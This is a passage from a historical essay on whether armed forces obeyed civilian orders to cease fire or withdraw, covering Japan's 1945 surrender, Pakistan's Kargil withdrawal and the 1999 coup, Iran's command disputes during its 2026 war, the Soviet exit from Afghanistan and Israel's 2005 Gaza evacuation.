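Some commanders ordered their men to stop fighting but waited for the formal signing before they surrendered. General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had about 40,000 sick, wounded and worn-out people with him in the mountains of Luzon, told the Americans on 26 August that he had passed on the order to cease hostilities. But he said he had no authority to surrender until he had formal notice of the signing in Tokyo. He came out on 2 September and signed the surrender the next day. He was correct that a ceasefire and a surrender were different,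 and waiting may have saved face, but the delay kept hungry men in the mountains for another week.

### Fighting after the ceasefire

Hasegawa shows that Stalin ordered landings in the Kurils, the island chain north of Japan, only after Japan had accepted the surrender terms. On 18 August a small Soviet force landed on Shumshu, at the northern end of the chain, and the Japanese garrison nearly destroyed it. According to the National WWII Museum, leaders in Tokyo feared that news of a victory would encourage other commands to fight on. The defenders ignored several orders to stop, including one in the emperor's name, before they complied.

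Frank calls the Soviet attack ill-advised, and it put the garrison in a very difficult position. Umezu had made an exception for troops under attack when he agreed to suspend operations on the 13th. Men who stopped firing while the enemy was still coming ashore could easily have been killed. That excuses the first hours of fighting more than it excuses the refusal of repeated orders, which presumably came from headquarters that knew about the landing. The Japanese were also winning, so they had less reason than most to want a ceasefire.

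A one-sided ceasefire is hard to keep, so the Japanese army in Manchuria, which was losing, needed the Soviet forces to join in. It told them by radio that its front-line troops had stopped moving and asked them to stop attacking too, above all around the city of Mutankiang (now Mudanjiang). The Waikato Times' *Claim That Not Enough Time Given* (1945) reports that the army promised hourly messages and proposed a direct link between the two headquarters.

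Distance from headquarters can't explain the last air attacks near Japan. Time's *The Surrender Job for an Emperor* complained that combat was still killing Allied personnel even around Tokyo, where headquarters should have been able to enforce its orders fastest. The Japanese admitted that their planes had attacked twelve Allied transports off Shikoku. A pilot with fuel can break a ceasefire alone, without the company of soldiers needed to hold a trench. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) counted 9,000 kamikaze aircraft in the home islands, so Umezu had been right to want the air commander's signature.

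The Americans also had trouble stopping their aircraft. When the order to suspend operations went out on the morning of 15 August, carrier planes were already on their way to Tokyo. One wave attacked, and the navy recalled the next before it reached its targets.

A year after the surrender, patrols in the Philippines were still bringing in men who had not heard of it. Twenty soldiers held out on Corregidor until New Year's Day 1946, and Onoda held out on Lubang for decades. But there was no organised resistance in Japan itself. The 4,200 American troops who flew into Atsugi airfield on 30 August landed among far larger Japanese forces. Thousands of Japanese soldiers guarded the road to Yokohama for MacArthur's convoy.

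### Why the forces complied

The emperor's authority was probably necessary to make the armed forces surrender, but it was not enough by itself. The plotters could not openly tell soldiers to defy him, so they forged an order to protect him and meant to hold him until he changed his mind. Yet commanders in China and the south at first refused to carry out his decision, and the Kuril garrison ignored an order in his name. In Tokyo, his decision took effect through Umezu and the other generals who signed the pledge.

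The princes seem to have persuaded the commanders overseas, who refused to surrender before they came and complied afterwards. But the message of 17 August reached the same commanders in the same few days, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the visits. A general who suspected that politicians had forced the emperor to surrender could question a prince who had just come from the palace, which he could not do with a broadcast.

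It is harder to know how many soldiers the Soviet argument persuaded, as historians have debated more about what persuaded Hirohito. Hasegawa believes the Soviet attack did more than the atomic bombs to bring about the decision to surrender. Frank thinks the bombs moved the emperor and the Soviet attack mattered mainly for getting the armies to comply. Under either view, the argument could have persuaded generals in China, who had Soviet troops advancing to their north.

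Defeat only partly explains why Japan's forces obeyed the order to surrender. Japan still had two and a half million equipped troops at home, and the army in China could probably have fought for months. But the high command had planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American invasion that the Allies would offer better terms. Suzuki said after the war that the atomic bombs had removed the need for the Americans to invade. By late August, an officer who wanted to fight on could no longer say what he hoped to gain.

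Keeping the throne gave such an officer a reason to think he had not failed. Shoji shows in *Japanese Termination of the Pacific War* that in June the government had cut its war aims to preserving the national order and defending the homeland. Suzuki later said that this had made the first steps towards peace possible. On 12 August Hirohito told Anami not to worry, because he had "conclusive proof" that the throne was safe.

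The Allies had not promised to keep the emperor. Their reply left Japan's form of government to its people. But it also required the emperor to order all his forces to stop fighting, so the Allies needed him in place at least until they did. Hasegawa thinks a clear American promise to keep him would have considerably weakened the opposition to surrender in Tokyo. A clear statement that the Allies meant to remove him would probably have strengthened it, because the officers who obeyed out of loyalty to the throne would have had to fight on to save it.

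## When the military can overrule the government, in Pakistan in 1999 and Iran in 2026

In Pakistan the senior generals were the people most likely to overthrow the government, whereas the Tokyo plot of August 1945 failed because the senior generals would not join it. By 1999 the army had ruled Pakistan for nearly half of the country's history. A prime minister had the legal right to order a withdrawal and to dismiss the army chief, but he had to consider what the army might do to him afterwards. Feaver's model leaves out this risk because it assumes that only the officer fears punishment.

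Such an order can still work, because the generals may also want to stop or be content to let a politician take the blame for stopping.

### The operation at Kargil

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. Near the Indian town of Kargil, they occupied mountain posts that the Indian army left empty each winter. From there they could fire on the road that supplied Indian forces further east. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, had planned the operation with three other generals.

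An Indian patrol walked into an ambush in late April. According to the encyclopedia article *Kargil Conflict, The*, Indian officers first took the intruders for Kashmiri militants and needed several weeks to realise they were trained soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry. Pakistan said they were mujahideen, independent fighters it did not control. India then released recordings of telephone calls in which Musharraf and his chief of general staff discussed the operation as their own.

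Accounts still differ on how much the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew. In February he had received his Indian counterpart in Lahore for a summit meant to begin a reconciliation, while his troops were already on the Indian side of the line. Musharraf wrote in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that the army had briefed Sharif several times from January onwards. Sharif has said that the army kept the operation from him. The Pakistani journalist Nasim Zehra, in *From Kargil to the Coup* (2018), concludes that the generals launched the operation without his clearance, but that he went along with it after they briefed him in May. Her version seems the most likely because it explains why he could be sincere at Lahore in February and still not order a withdrawal in May.

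### Washington, 4 July 1999

By early July India was retaking the peaks one by one, and Sharif flew to Washington to see President Clinton. American records suggest that he asked for the meeting himself, according to Open's *Kargil and Clinton*. The fullest account comes from Bruce Riedel, the White House aide who sat in on the talks. *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (Riedel, 2010), his chapter in Peter Lavoy's edited volume on the conflict, reports Sharif's warning that fundamentalists at home would move against him if he withdrew with nothing to show for it. In a passage that Dawn quotes, Riedel writes that Sharif "wanted desperately" to find a way of leaving Kargil "with some cover".

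Clinton gave Sharif very little. According to a book excerpt in Outlook India's *Excerpts*, Clinton had a press statement ready for the evening news that blamed Pakistan for the whole crisis, and Sharif turned pale when he heard of it. Clinton also told him that the Pakistani army was preparing nuclear missiles. Musharraf later denied this, saying the weapons were not yet operational. If Riedel is right, Pakistan's prime minister may have learned of his own army's preparations from Clinton.

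The two men said in a joint statement that "concrete steps" would be taken to restore the Line of Control. In return, Clinton promised only to take a personal interest in getting India and Pakistan to talk again.

Riedel wrote as an American official who had helped to bring about the result, and he couldn't see what was happening inside the Pakistani army. Dawn reports his view that it was unclear during the crisis who was in charge in Islamabad.

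### Taking the troops off the ridges

Pakistan's government couldn't openly order the fighters home because it had claimed they were mujahideen it didn't command. Instead, the cabinet's defence committee publicly appealed to the mujahideen to help resolve the situation. Militant groups rejected the appeal, but that made little difference on the ridges, where the men were mostly soldiers and got their orders from the army.

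The army's part was much more regular. On 11 July the two countries' directors of military operations met at the Attari border crossing and agreed on a withdrawal by sector, beginning at Kaksar. It was to take less than a week, and India soon extended the deadline slightly. Most of the troops left in that period. Indian forces attacked the positions that remained, and on 26 July India announced that the last intruders had gone. The withdrawal therefore began about a week after the Washington meeting, and the fighting ended about three weeks after it.

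The last clashes don't prove that anyone refused to leave. Men on a high ridge, short of food and under artillery fire, may not have been able to get down in time. Each side also accused the other of breaking the arrangement.

Pakistani accounts often say that the army lost many men during the retreat. This is plausible, because soldiers walking down an open slope are easier to hit than soldiers in stone bunkers. But nobody can say with confidence how many died because of the withdrawal, since even the total number of deaths is uncertain. Musharraf gave 357, the army later listed 453 names, and Sharif has spoken of thousands.

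### Who wanted to withdraw

According to Musharraf, the army was holding its ground and the politicians gave it up. He wrote that Sharif asked him repeatedly, just before flying to Washington, whether to accept a ceasefire and a withdrawal. He answered each time that the military position was favourable and that the political decision was Sharif's. Sharif says that the army was losing badly, that Musharraf wanted him to go to Washington, and that he went to save the army's honour.

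The course of the fighting supports Sharif's account of the military position. Indian troops took the Tololing ridge in mid-June and Tiger Hill, above the supply road, on the day of the Washington meeting. But this doesn't show that Musharraf asked for a withdrawal. By his own account he gave no recommendation, which was a safe answer for a general in his position, because the army could go on fighting if Sharif kept the troops in place and could say that it had been winning if he withdrew them.

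This ambiguity probably helped the order succeed. Musharraf could carry it out without admitting defeat, and an army chief convinced that he was about to win might well have tried to get round a prime minister's promise to Clinton.

### From the withdrawal to the coup

On 12 October 1999, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka, Sharif dismissed him and appointed the head of military intelligence, Ziauddin Butt, in his place. The authorities closed Karachi airport to Musharraf's airliner. Troops seized the prime minister's house and the state television station, and others seized the airport so that the aircraft, by then short of fuel, could land. A court later sentenced Sharif to life in prison for hijacking, and he went into exile.

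Two of the generals who had planned Kargil with Musharraf, Mahmud Ahmed and Mohammed Aziz Khan, led the takeover while he was in the air. Shahid Aziz, another general who took part, later wrote that Musharraf had authorised them before his trip to act if Sharif tried to remove him.

Some argue that Kargil caused the coup by destroying what trust there was between Sharif and the army. Officers resented the prime minister because they believed he had thrown away their gains in Washington. Sharif had reason to fear an army chief who had taken the country to war behind his back. Each expected the other to move against him, and by September the American government was worried enough to warn publicly against any unconstitutional change.

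Kargil probably doesn't fully explain the coup. A year earlier, with no military defeat in dispute, Sharif had forced out the previous army chief, Jehangir Karamat, for proposing a national security council. Karamat went quietly, and many officers resolved that no other chief should be removed that way. In September 1999 Sharif also made Musharraf chairman of the joint chiefs, which appeared to ease the tension between them. The immediate cause of the coup was Sharif's dismissal of Musharraf, and the army might have reacted the same way without Kargil.

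So Kargil probably made Musharraf's dismissal more likely, and it gave the generals closest to him a strong personal motive to resist it. The withdrawal order alone probably would not have brought Sharif down, since the army obeyed it and then left him in office for three months. But a later prime minister could easily draw the cruder lesson that the army may obey one order to withdraw and then remove him for it.

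### Iran's mosaic defence

In Pakistan it was clear who was prime minister and who commanded the army, but in Iran in 2026 it was often unclear who had the right to order forces to stop fighting. The first American and Israeli strikes, on 28 February, had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls Iran's ballistic missiles, had answered only to him.

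The Guards had prepared for the loss of their leaders. Under a doctrine called decentralised mosaic defence, developed over about two decades, they spread commanders, missile units and launchers across the country. *Iran's war doctrine revealed*, by Hilotin, explains that regional commanders can fight on by themselves if they lose contact with Tehran. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, boasted that bombing the capital would not affect Iran's ability to fight. In such a force, a commander who hears nothing keeps fighting by default. The authority that lets him fight on after a strike on Tehran also lets him keep firing after leaders there have decided to stop.

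Signs of this appeared in the first days. Oman had recently mediated between Iran and the United States. When it was attacked, Araghchi said in an interview on 1 March that this "was not our choice". He described Iran's military units as "independent and somehow isolated", acting on general instructions given in advance (Arab Times, *Iran’s military units are acting independently*, 2026). Two days later the General Staff denied that Iran had struck Oman (Daily Sabah, *Iran rejects any military attack on Oman amid Gulf conflict*, 2026).

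On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of three men on a temporary leadership council, apologised to neighbouring states for Iran's strikes on them. He said the forces had "acted on their own initiative" after losing their commanders, as translated in Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026). Argus Media's *Iran says to halt strikes on neighbours unless attacked* (2026) reports that the council had now told them not to attack neighbours unless attacks on Iran came from those countries. Within hours the Guards announced a strike on Al Dhafra, an air base near Abu Dhabi that American forces use. The United Arab Emirates reported intercepting 119 drones and 15 ballistic missiles that day, according to To Vima (2026). The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026) describes how Pezeshkian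 backed away from the apology the next day after hardliners criticised him.

The Associated Press's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) took the continued fire as a sign that the politicians could not fully command the armed forces. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that mosaic defence was the reason. The council's order had an exception, and the armed forces' spokesman used it at once, saying that Iran had hit only countries that gave America space to attack. According to the same report, the American strikes were not coming from the states under fire, so this was at best a generous reading of the exception. But that reading came from headquarters, and the Guards openly announced the Al Dhafra strike, neither of which would be expected if a missile crew cut off from command had fired on its own.

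Both Araghchi and Pezeshkian had a motive to blame isolated units, because it let them apologise without admitting that Tehran had chosen the targets. But the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, cited opposition media reports from April that Pezeshkian had privately accused the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi, and the head of the joint command of escalating "unilaterally".

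The ceasefire of 8 April is a better test of the doctrine because there was now an agreed halt. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Iranian fire at Israel and the Gulf states stopped for a time after the announcement, then seemed to start again. ACLED (2026), which collects data on conflicts, describes that morning's attacks on four Gulf states as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan island. Kuwait alone reported 42 drones and four ballistic missiles, according to Fox News. If dozens of cut-off units had been slow to hear of the ceasefire, the firing should have died away unevenly. A pause followed by retaliation looks more like a force under somebody's control, although the reports are too rough to rule out that some units fired because they had not yet heard.

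Mosaic defence therefore probably made it harder to restrain the missile units in the first week of March, when communications were at their worst, but there is little evidence that it mattered much after that. The regime seems to have wanted more central control. In August the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, ordered the merger of the General Staff with the wartime joint command. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the merger was meant to speed up decisions and improve coordination after the loss of so many commanders.

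### The Strait of Hormuz on 17 and 18 April

About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iran had choked off traffic there during the war, and the United States had responded by blockading Iranian ports. On Friday 17 April, as a truce in Lebanon took hold, Araghchi posted that the strait was "completely open" to commercial ships. President Trump welcomed the news but said the blockade would "remain in full force" until there was a deal, Fortune (2026) reported.

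A man who said he belonged to the Guards' navy then told ships by marine radio that the strait was still closed and that they needed permission to pass. The Wall Street Journal obtained a recording of the message, which i24NEWS describes in *Iran Hormuz reversal exposes potential rift between regime leaders and hard-liners*. Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, called Araghchi's post bad and incomplete. Fars, another such agency, quoted a source who said that military ships and any ships or cargo linked to hostile countries could not pass, and that other ships had to use Iran's route and coordinate with its forces (Iran International).

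On Saturday the joint command announced that control of the strait had "returned to its previous state" because of the blockade, according to MIA's *Iran reimposes control over Strait of Hormuz, citing US blockade* (2026). The Guards' navy declared that no vessel was allowed to pass. At least four ships came under attack and turned back.

The Institute for the Study of War concluded that the Guards had overruled Araghchi. It thought Vahidi and his circle had probably taken control of the negotiations as well as the fighting, and had attacked the ships partly to show their rivals at home that they were in control. Some of its evidence on the infighting comes from opposition media, which have an interest in showing the regime falling apart. The Jerusalem Post considered whether Tehran was staging the quarrel to win concessions, an old tactic, but thought this quarrel looked more genuine.

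The other interpretation is that Iran closed the strait again because it got nothing in return for opening it. The joint command gave that reason, as did Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and one of the leaders of the negotiating team, who said the strait would not stay open under a blockade (The New Region). Gregory Brew, an analyst at Eurasia Group, saw "miscommunication, not serious divisions", though he added that the outcome was consistent with the military's growing power. *Iran's Hormuz whiplash highlights divide within regime as U.S. blockade tightens* (Ma, 2026) quotes him alongside analysts who saw a factional fight.

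The blockade adequately explains the decision to close the strait, but not the radio message to ships that the strait had never opened, which was sent before the joint command announced any reversal. It also doesn't explain why the four ships, one of them probably Iranian, seem to have been on the route Iran itself had laid down. The Guards' navy either had no order to let ships through or ignored one.

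The first is more likely, and in that case "overruled" is slightly too strong. Araghchi, as foreign minister, had no command over the navy, and he had posted a policy on social media that the navy had not agreed to carry out. Mojtaba Khamenei was the person entitled to give it orders. Hirohito's generals could ask him what he had decided, but Khamenei was reportedly badly injured, and nobody outside a small circle could tell whether he had decided anything.

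### From the June memorandum to December

The politicians could still prevail. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Pezeshkian persuaded Mojtaba Khamenei in June to approve a memorandum with the United States on ending the war, partly by stressing the harm the blockade was doing. The two governments signed it on 18 June and gave themselves 60 days to settle the remaining issues.

Within days the Guards' navy rejected a safe route that Oman and the UN's shipping agency had proposed for stranded ships, calling it "unacceptable and completely dangerous" (Institute for the Study of War). By 28 June the United States had struck Iran again, and the Guards had said they carried out attacks in Bahrain and Kuwait, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. After more American strikes on 11 July, the Guards declared the strait closed until further notice, but the American military said it was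 open (Argus Media). The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

Iranian officials seem to blame American bad faith, rather than the Guards, for the collapse. Whether or not they are right, that explanation hurt the people who had argued for the memorandum. On 21 August Pezeshkian said it would be better to end the war now, and Fars attacked him for showing weakness.

By late autumn, Araghchi was offering a two-step plan. Washington would meet its commitments on the first day, including lifting recent sanctions, and Iran would reopen the strait and start talks on the second day (Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026)). On 4 December, Mohsen Rezaei, the former Guards commander who now heads the Supreme National Security Council, ruled out concessions over the strait, according to Sputnik's *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

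The next day Araghchi repeated that the plan was on the table. In an interview published the same day, the commander of the Guards' navy, Ali Azmaei, said that the strait remained closed and that his men were waiting for American warships to come close enough to sink (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). He claimed that only five or six ships a day were getting through, down from a pre-war monthly total of more than 3,600. His claim is hard to reconcile with Babel Street's *Iran Conflict Updates* (2026), a digest of the Institute's reports, which describes oil flows near their pre-war level in October and substantial traffic in early November.

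The two statements of 5 December don't strictly contradict each other, since Araghchi was offering to open a strait that Azmaei said was shut. But under the plan, Washington would have to act first, and Azmaei's navy would have to carry out the second day's steps.

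## Planned withdrawals from Afghanistan in 1988–89 and Gaza in 2005

The Soviet government ordered its army out of Afghanistan in 1988, and the Israeli government ordered its army out of the Gaza Strip in 2005. Both governments had much firmer control of their armies than Iran's politicians had of theirs in 2026. Both armies had months to prepare and finished by their deadlines.

Soviet commanders expected guerrillas to attack their columns on mountain roads as they left Afghanistan. In Gaza, Israeli commanders worried more that their own soldiers would refuse to remove Israeli settlers from their homes.

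### The Geneva timetable

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a communist government, and spent nine years fighting guerrillas known as the mujahideen. Savranskaya and Blanton (2009), in *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989*, write that Moscow decided in 1985 to leave but delayed because it worried about saving face and keeping Afghanistan stable. Most of the delay was therefore political, as the army needed nine months to withdraw once it had a date.

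In the Geneva Accords of 14 April 1988, Afghanistan and Pakistan promised not to interfere in each other's affairs, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter Dated 22 April 1988 from the Secretary-General* (1988), set 15 May as the start of the Soviet withdrawal. Half the troops had to leave by 15 August and the rest by 15 February 1989, nine months after the start. The accords set no target between those two dates.

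Phillips (1988), in *America's Responsibility in the Afghan Peace*, put the Soviet force at 115,000. Grau, in *Breaking Contact Without Leaving Chaos*, counted 100,300, but he left out military advisers and interior ministry and KGB troops, which may explain part of the difference.

The Soviet defence ministry issued its withdrawal order on 7 April, a week before the treaty was signed. The order set the sequence in which garrisons would leave and the measures for guarding the roads. Grau writes that the staffs worked out the plan while diplomats were still negotiating. Arntson (2014), in *The Soviet Withdrawal From Afghanistan*, thinks the staffs had little more than a month to prepare it, because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, surprised them in February by announcing that the withdrawal would begin in May.

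### Emptying the garrisons

The 40th Army, the Soviet force in Afghanistan, closed small posts such as Asadabad and Bamian in April and early May and moved their men back to their parent regiments. Over the summer it left ten large garrisons, including Jalalabad, Ghazni and Kandahar. It held the road from Kabul north to the Soviet border, which most of the remaining troops would have to use.

Even at the start of the withdrawal, most of the army's combat battalions were on guard duty, and by Grau's count only 30 of the 93 were free to attack. By mid-October the army had half as many men but still needed 15 battalions to guard the roads, as it had in the spring. Only 5 of its 56 battalions were free, which would have left a commander few troops for a new offensive.

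The first brigade to leave was about 3,000 men from Jalalabad, and 10,000 to 12,000 Soviet and Afghan troops guarded its road to Kabul. Aircraft lit the ground around its overnight stops so that guerrillas could not approach unseen. For the final stage, the 40th Army lined the road with armoured vehicles and artillery. As the last column passed, the vehicles at the southern end pulled out and joined the back of it. Pakistan's soldiers at Kargil, by contrast, had to start down from the ridges at about a week's notice.

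The army's commander, General Boris Gromov, also held his officers responsible for casualties. Arntson quotes him saying that for every man killed at an outpost or airfield, the commander "must bear the strictest punishment". This gave his officers the opposite incentive to that of the American division commanders on 11 November 1918. The army lost 39 men between 1 and 15 February 1989.

Much of the safety on the roads came from deals with the enemy. The Soviets arranged local ceasefires, hired local guards and paid some guerrilla groups not to attack. Their most important deal was with Ahmad Shah Massoud, whose forces in the Panjshir Valley could reach the road north of Kabul. Kalinovsky (2009) notes in *A Long Goodbye* that Soviet negotiators accepted ceasefires that didn't necessarily cover the Afghan army. Arntson calls this selfish and short-sighted, because the guerrillas could attack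 Afghan troops as soon as the Soviets had gone. The complaint is fair, but the guerrillas were trying to overthrow the Afghan government and might not have agreed to a truce with it on any terms.

The Soviet army found it harder to hand over its bases than to leave them. At Jalalabad the soldiers repaired everything, made up the bunks with clean linen and slept outside on the last night to keep the barracks clean. They left three months' ammunition, fuel and food. The commander of the Afghan 1st Corps signed for it all on the morning of 14 May, and the brigade left. By that afternoon Afghan troops had stripped the buildings, taking even the doors and window frames. Several days later the same commander asked Kabul for urgent supplies and said that the Soviets had never left these supplies. After that, the 40th Army filmed its handovers and insisted on a signature from the Afghan defence ministry.

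The timetable fixed how many soldiers had to leave by August, but not which ones. The original plan was to clear all of western Afghanistan first. The Afghan president, Mohammad Najibullah, said he was not ready to take over there, so the Soviet army kept Herat and Shindand for the time being and left Konduz, in the north, instead. UN inspectors confirmed that 50,200 men had gone, which met the target. But the mujahideen then captured Konduz and held it until Afghan troops and Soviet bombers drove them out.

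### The pause of November 1988

The second half of the force was due to start leaving in November, before the worst of the snow. On 5 November Moscow suspended the withdrawal.

Najibullah had asked for the halt through his two main supporters in Moscow, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and KGB head Vladimir Kriuchkov. Gorbachev also hoped to pressure Pakistan, which was still helping to arm the mujahideen. In September he had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that officials should stop saying Soviet troops would leave no matter what. American diplomats thought this was a bluff. Kalinovsky thinks they were right and that Gorbachev probably never considered cancelling the withdrawal.

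The army wanted to continue the withdrawal. Gromov objected that a halt would violate the accords, require large operations in the north that would endanger the highway, and make the refugee problem worse. His first objection was weak if the halt was temporary, because the accords required no departures between August and February. Kalinovsky thinks Gromov was most worried about the highway.

By Grau's account, the pause lasted until 2 January, which left the army about half the time it had planned on. Roughly 50,000 men had left during the 92 days of the first phase, or about 550 a day. The army now had to move another 50,000 in 44 days, or about 1,140 a day, and more than 30,000 of them had to go through the Salang tunnel, high in the Hindu Kush, in midwinter. Gromov couldn't start moving his troops north from Kabul at once because of fog, ice and sub-zero temperatures.

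Arntson partly blames the planners, asking why they scheduled the second phase for November when they could have sent 20,000 to 25,000 men through the tunnel in September or October. It's a good question, since everyone knew when the snow would come. An earlier start would have left time to spare when the politicians changed their minds.

Grau draws a different lesson, that a fixed timetable with no political conditions "is a recipe for trouble". He thinks a treaty should let the departing army stop or turn back if the other side breaks its promises. But Pakistan broke its promises throughout, so a conditional withdrawal might never have finished. Najibullah, who wanted the troops to stay, would also have had a strong reason to report violations, as Israeli commanders had in October 1973.

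### Operation Typhoon

Najibullah wanted the Soviets to destroy Massoud before they left. General Valentin Varennikov, the most senior Soviet officer in Kabul, thought this would be dangerous and futile. In August 1988 he wrote to the defence minister, Dmitrii Yazov, that Afghan intelligence had failed to locate Massoud for eight years. He warned that an attack would bring heavy losses and might disrupt the withdrawal. Moscow had ordered a similar strike that January, but Varennikov's staff brought aerial photographs of the snow-covered mountains to Moscow and got the operation set aside.

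The generals did more than give advice. Arntson, drawing on Rodric Braithwaite's history of the war, *Afgantsy* (2011), describes a December 1988 plan for a self-governing Tajik region in the north, where Massoud would keep his own forces. Varennikov and the Soviet ambassador approved it, but Najibullah and his supporters in Moscow rejected it. Kriuchkov had already complained that military intelligence was running its own policy. Gorbachev told the Politburo that it must carry out its own line and "not adapt it to individuals in the General Staff". He had a point, because Varennikov was not only arguing against an attack, as an officer may, but also negotiating Afghanistan's future with a man his government regarded as an enemy.

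In mid-January 1989 Shevardnadze visited Kabul and promised Najibullah to push for a major operation against Massoud. He then got it approved in Moscow. Some officers talked of refusing to fight or returning their medals, though none seem to have done so. Varennikov asked the ambassador, Yulii Vorontsov, what to do. Vorontsov told him to obey the order but strike only where nobody lived.

The army attacked from 23 to 25 January in Operation Typhoon. Grau reports more than 1,000 air sorties and 400 massed artillery strikes, and repeats a Soviet claim to have killed over 600 guerrillas. According to Kalinovsky, the army limited itself to artillery fired from the highway, which still did extensive damage to villages. His account conflicts with Grau's report of air sorties. It relies on later interviews with Vorontsov and with General Aleksandr Liakhovskii, who had helped to argue against the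 earlier strike, and both men had reason to remember the army as restrained.

If Kalinovsky's account is right, Varennikov unusually reinterpreted an order so that he could fight less, whereas Admiral Scheer had reinterpreted one in October 1918 so that he could fight. A paper that went to the Politburo as the strikes began, included in the CPSU Politburo's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision of 24 January 1989* (1989), suggests that the army had also stalled. It says that an order to defeat Massoud "was not carried out when the time was ripe". Yazov, the defence minister, was among those who signed this criticism of his own commanders.

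The military case for the operation was weak. Grau points out that Massoud had not threatened the withdrawal, and that more than half of the second-phase troops had already left. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Try to Keep Afghan Lifeline Open* reported that Gromov credited the operation with preventing guerrilla attacks on his convoys, while rebel spokesmen said that Massoud had been showing restraint. The rebels' version is more likely, because Massoud had agreed to let the Soviets pass and had kept the agreement before the bombardment. Even if Gromov thought his orders were pointless, he could hardly have told reporters so.

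Gorbachev had more to consider than the road. Kalinovsky thinks he wanted to give Najibullah some breathing space, show allies elsewhere that Moscow stood by its friends, and keep Kriuchkov's support at home. Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong covers such a decision. The heavy losses Varennikov had predicted did not occur, either because the army limited the operation or because Massoud chose not to retaliate. But the three days of shelling changed little, and by ordering it Gorbachev endangered soldiers who still had to drive past Massoud's valley.

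### The troops who nearly stayed

Three weeks before the withdrawal deadline, Shevardnadze was still trying to keep 10,000 to 15,000 men in Afghanistan to guard the highway to Kabul. The paper of 23 January set out several ways to do it. Moscow could openly leave a division of about 12,000, or withdraw everyone and then send units back to escort food convoys. It could also leave soldiers at the most important points, including the Salang pass, and explain that they were "slightly delayed" because the Afghans had not yet taken over their posts. This last option would have roughly followed the wording of the accords but defeated their purpose.

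The paper proposed using volunteers, paid 800 to 1,000 roubles a month. Kalinovsky writes that even officers didn't earn that much at the time. The high pay suggests that those who wrote the paper doubted whether conscripts who had expected to go home would stay willingly.

Varennikov objected that such a small force would itself need supplies and support. When the Politburo met on 24 January, Gorbachev dismissed Shevardnadze's argument as "empty, hawkish babble". The minutes, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Leave Afghanistan* (2016), record a decision to help Afghan forces secure the highway themselves, if necessary by supplying them with food.

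The public deadline probably did more than the generals to ensure that no division stayed behind. The paper itself warned that staying past 15 February could cause "extremely undesirable complications in the international arena", and that most countries at the UN would probably not accept a remaining division. Gorbachev had overruled the army on the pause and on Typhoon, neither of which put the final date at risk, but he refused to miss a deadline that foreign governments and journalists could check. Governments usually set timetables to control their soldiers, but the army was already keen to leave, so this one mostly restrained the ministers.

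The last Soviet unit left Kabul on 4 February. On 15 February Gromov got out of his vehicle on the bridge over the border river and walked the rest of the way across. openDemocracy's *Leaving Afghanistan* describes the scene as choreographed for the foreign press. Gromov said that no Soviet troops remained behind him, which was not quite true because some advisers had stayed.

Najibullah's government lasted until April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Grau considers the withdrawal an excellent model for other armies. Arntson agrees that it was generally well organised but disputes that it left Najibullah in a tenable position. Preparation got the troops out safely and on time, but Najibullah's survival depended much more on the money, flour and weapons that Moscow kept sending him.

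### Removing the settlers from Gaza

Israel's withdrawal in 2005 was much quicker. Ariel Sharon's government planned to remove between 8,000 and 9,000 settlers from 21 settlements in the Gaza Strip and four in the northern West Bank, then pull the army out of Gaza. The army had allowed several weeks to move the settlers, but it began removing them by force on 17 August, emptied the last Gaza settlement on 22 August and finished in the West Bank the next day. The last troops left Gaza on 12 September. Estimates of the number of soldiers and police involved range from about 40,000 to more than 50,000, or several for every settler.

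Opponents of the plan tried to stop it by persuading soldiers not to take part. Avraham Shapira, a former chief rabbi, ruled that Jewish law forbade soldiers to help. His ruling mattered because many religious soldiers served through seminaries that combine study with military service, and some of their teachers agreed with him. The organisers of one petition claimed that 10,000 people had pledged to refuse. Other rabbis, including Shlomo Aviner, opposed organised refusal because they feared it would break up the army.

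The army recorded only 63 refusals. One of the best known came in June, before the evacuation, when Corporal Avi Bieber refused to take part in the demolition of empty buildings near a settlement. The army sentenced him to 56 days in prison.

These figures don't show that the threats were empty. Many who signed petitions were reservists, and the army never asked them to evacuate anyone. The count also leaves out soldiers who avoided the task without openly refusing it, for instance by reporting sick or reaching an understanding with their commander. Israelis call this "grey refusal", and nobody knows how common it was.

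### How the army kept refusals down

In Gaza, the Israeli army arranged its forces in rings. Soldiers in the innermost ring went into the houses and carried people out. Others sealed off the settlement, guarded it against Palestinian fire or stopped protesters on the roads. A religious soldier in an outer ring could tell himself that he was protecting Jews and had evicted nobody. Commanders therefore needed complete reliability only from the minority of soldiers who evicted residents.

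For the innermost ring in Gaza, Israel relied heavily on police, career soldiers and officer cadets. It avoided calling up reservists for this ring and largely kept companies of seminary students away from the houses. An army can leave out units it doubts only if it has enough others. Israel had far more soldiers than it needed to move 9,000 people, whereas in 1918 Admiral Hipper could not move his battleships without the stokers who objected.

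The Gaza evacuation teams were unarmed. They had rehearsed for weeks to lessen the shock of the real evacuation, with other soldiers playing residents who shouted, wept and pleaded. Commanders told them to act with sensitivity and determination.

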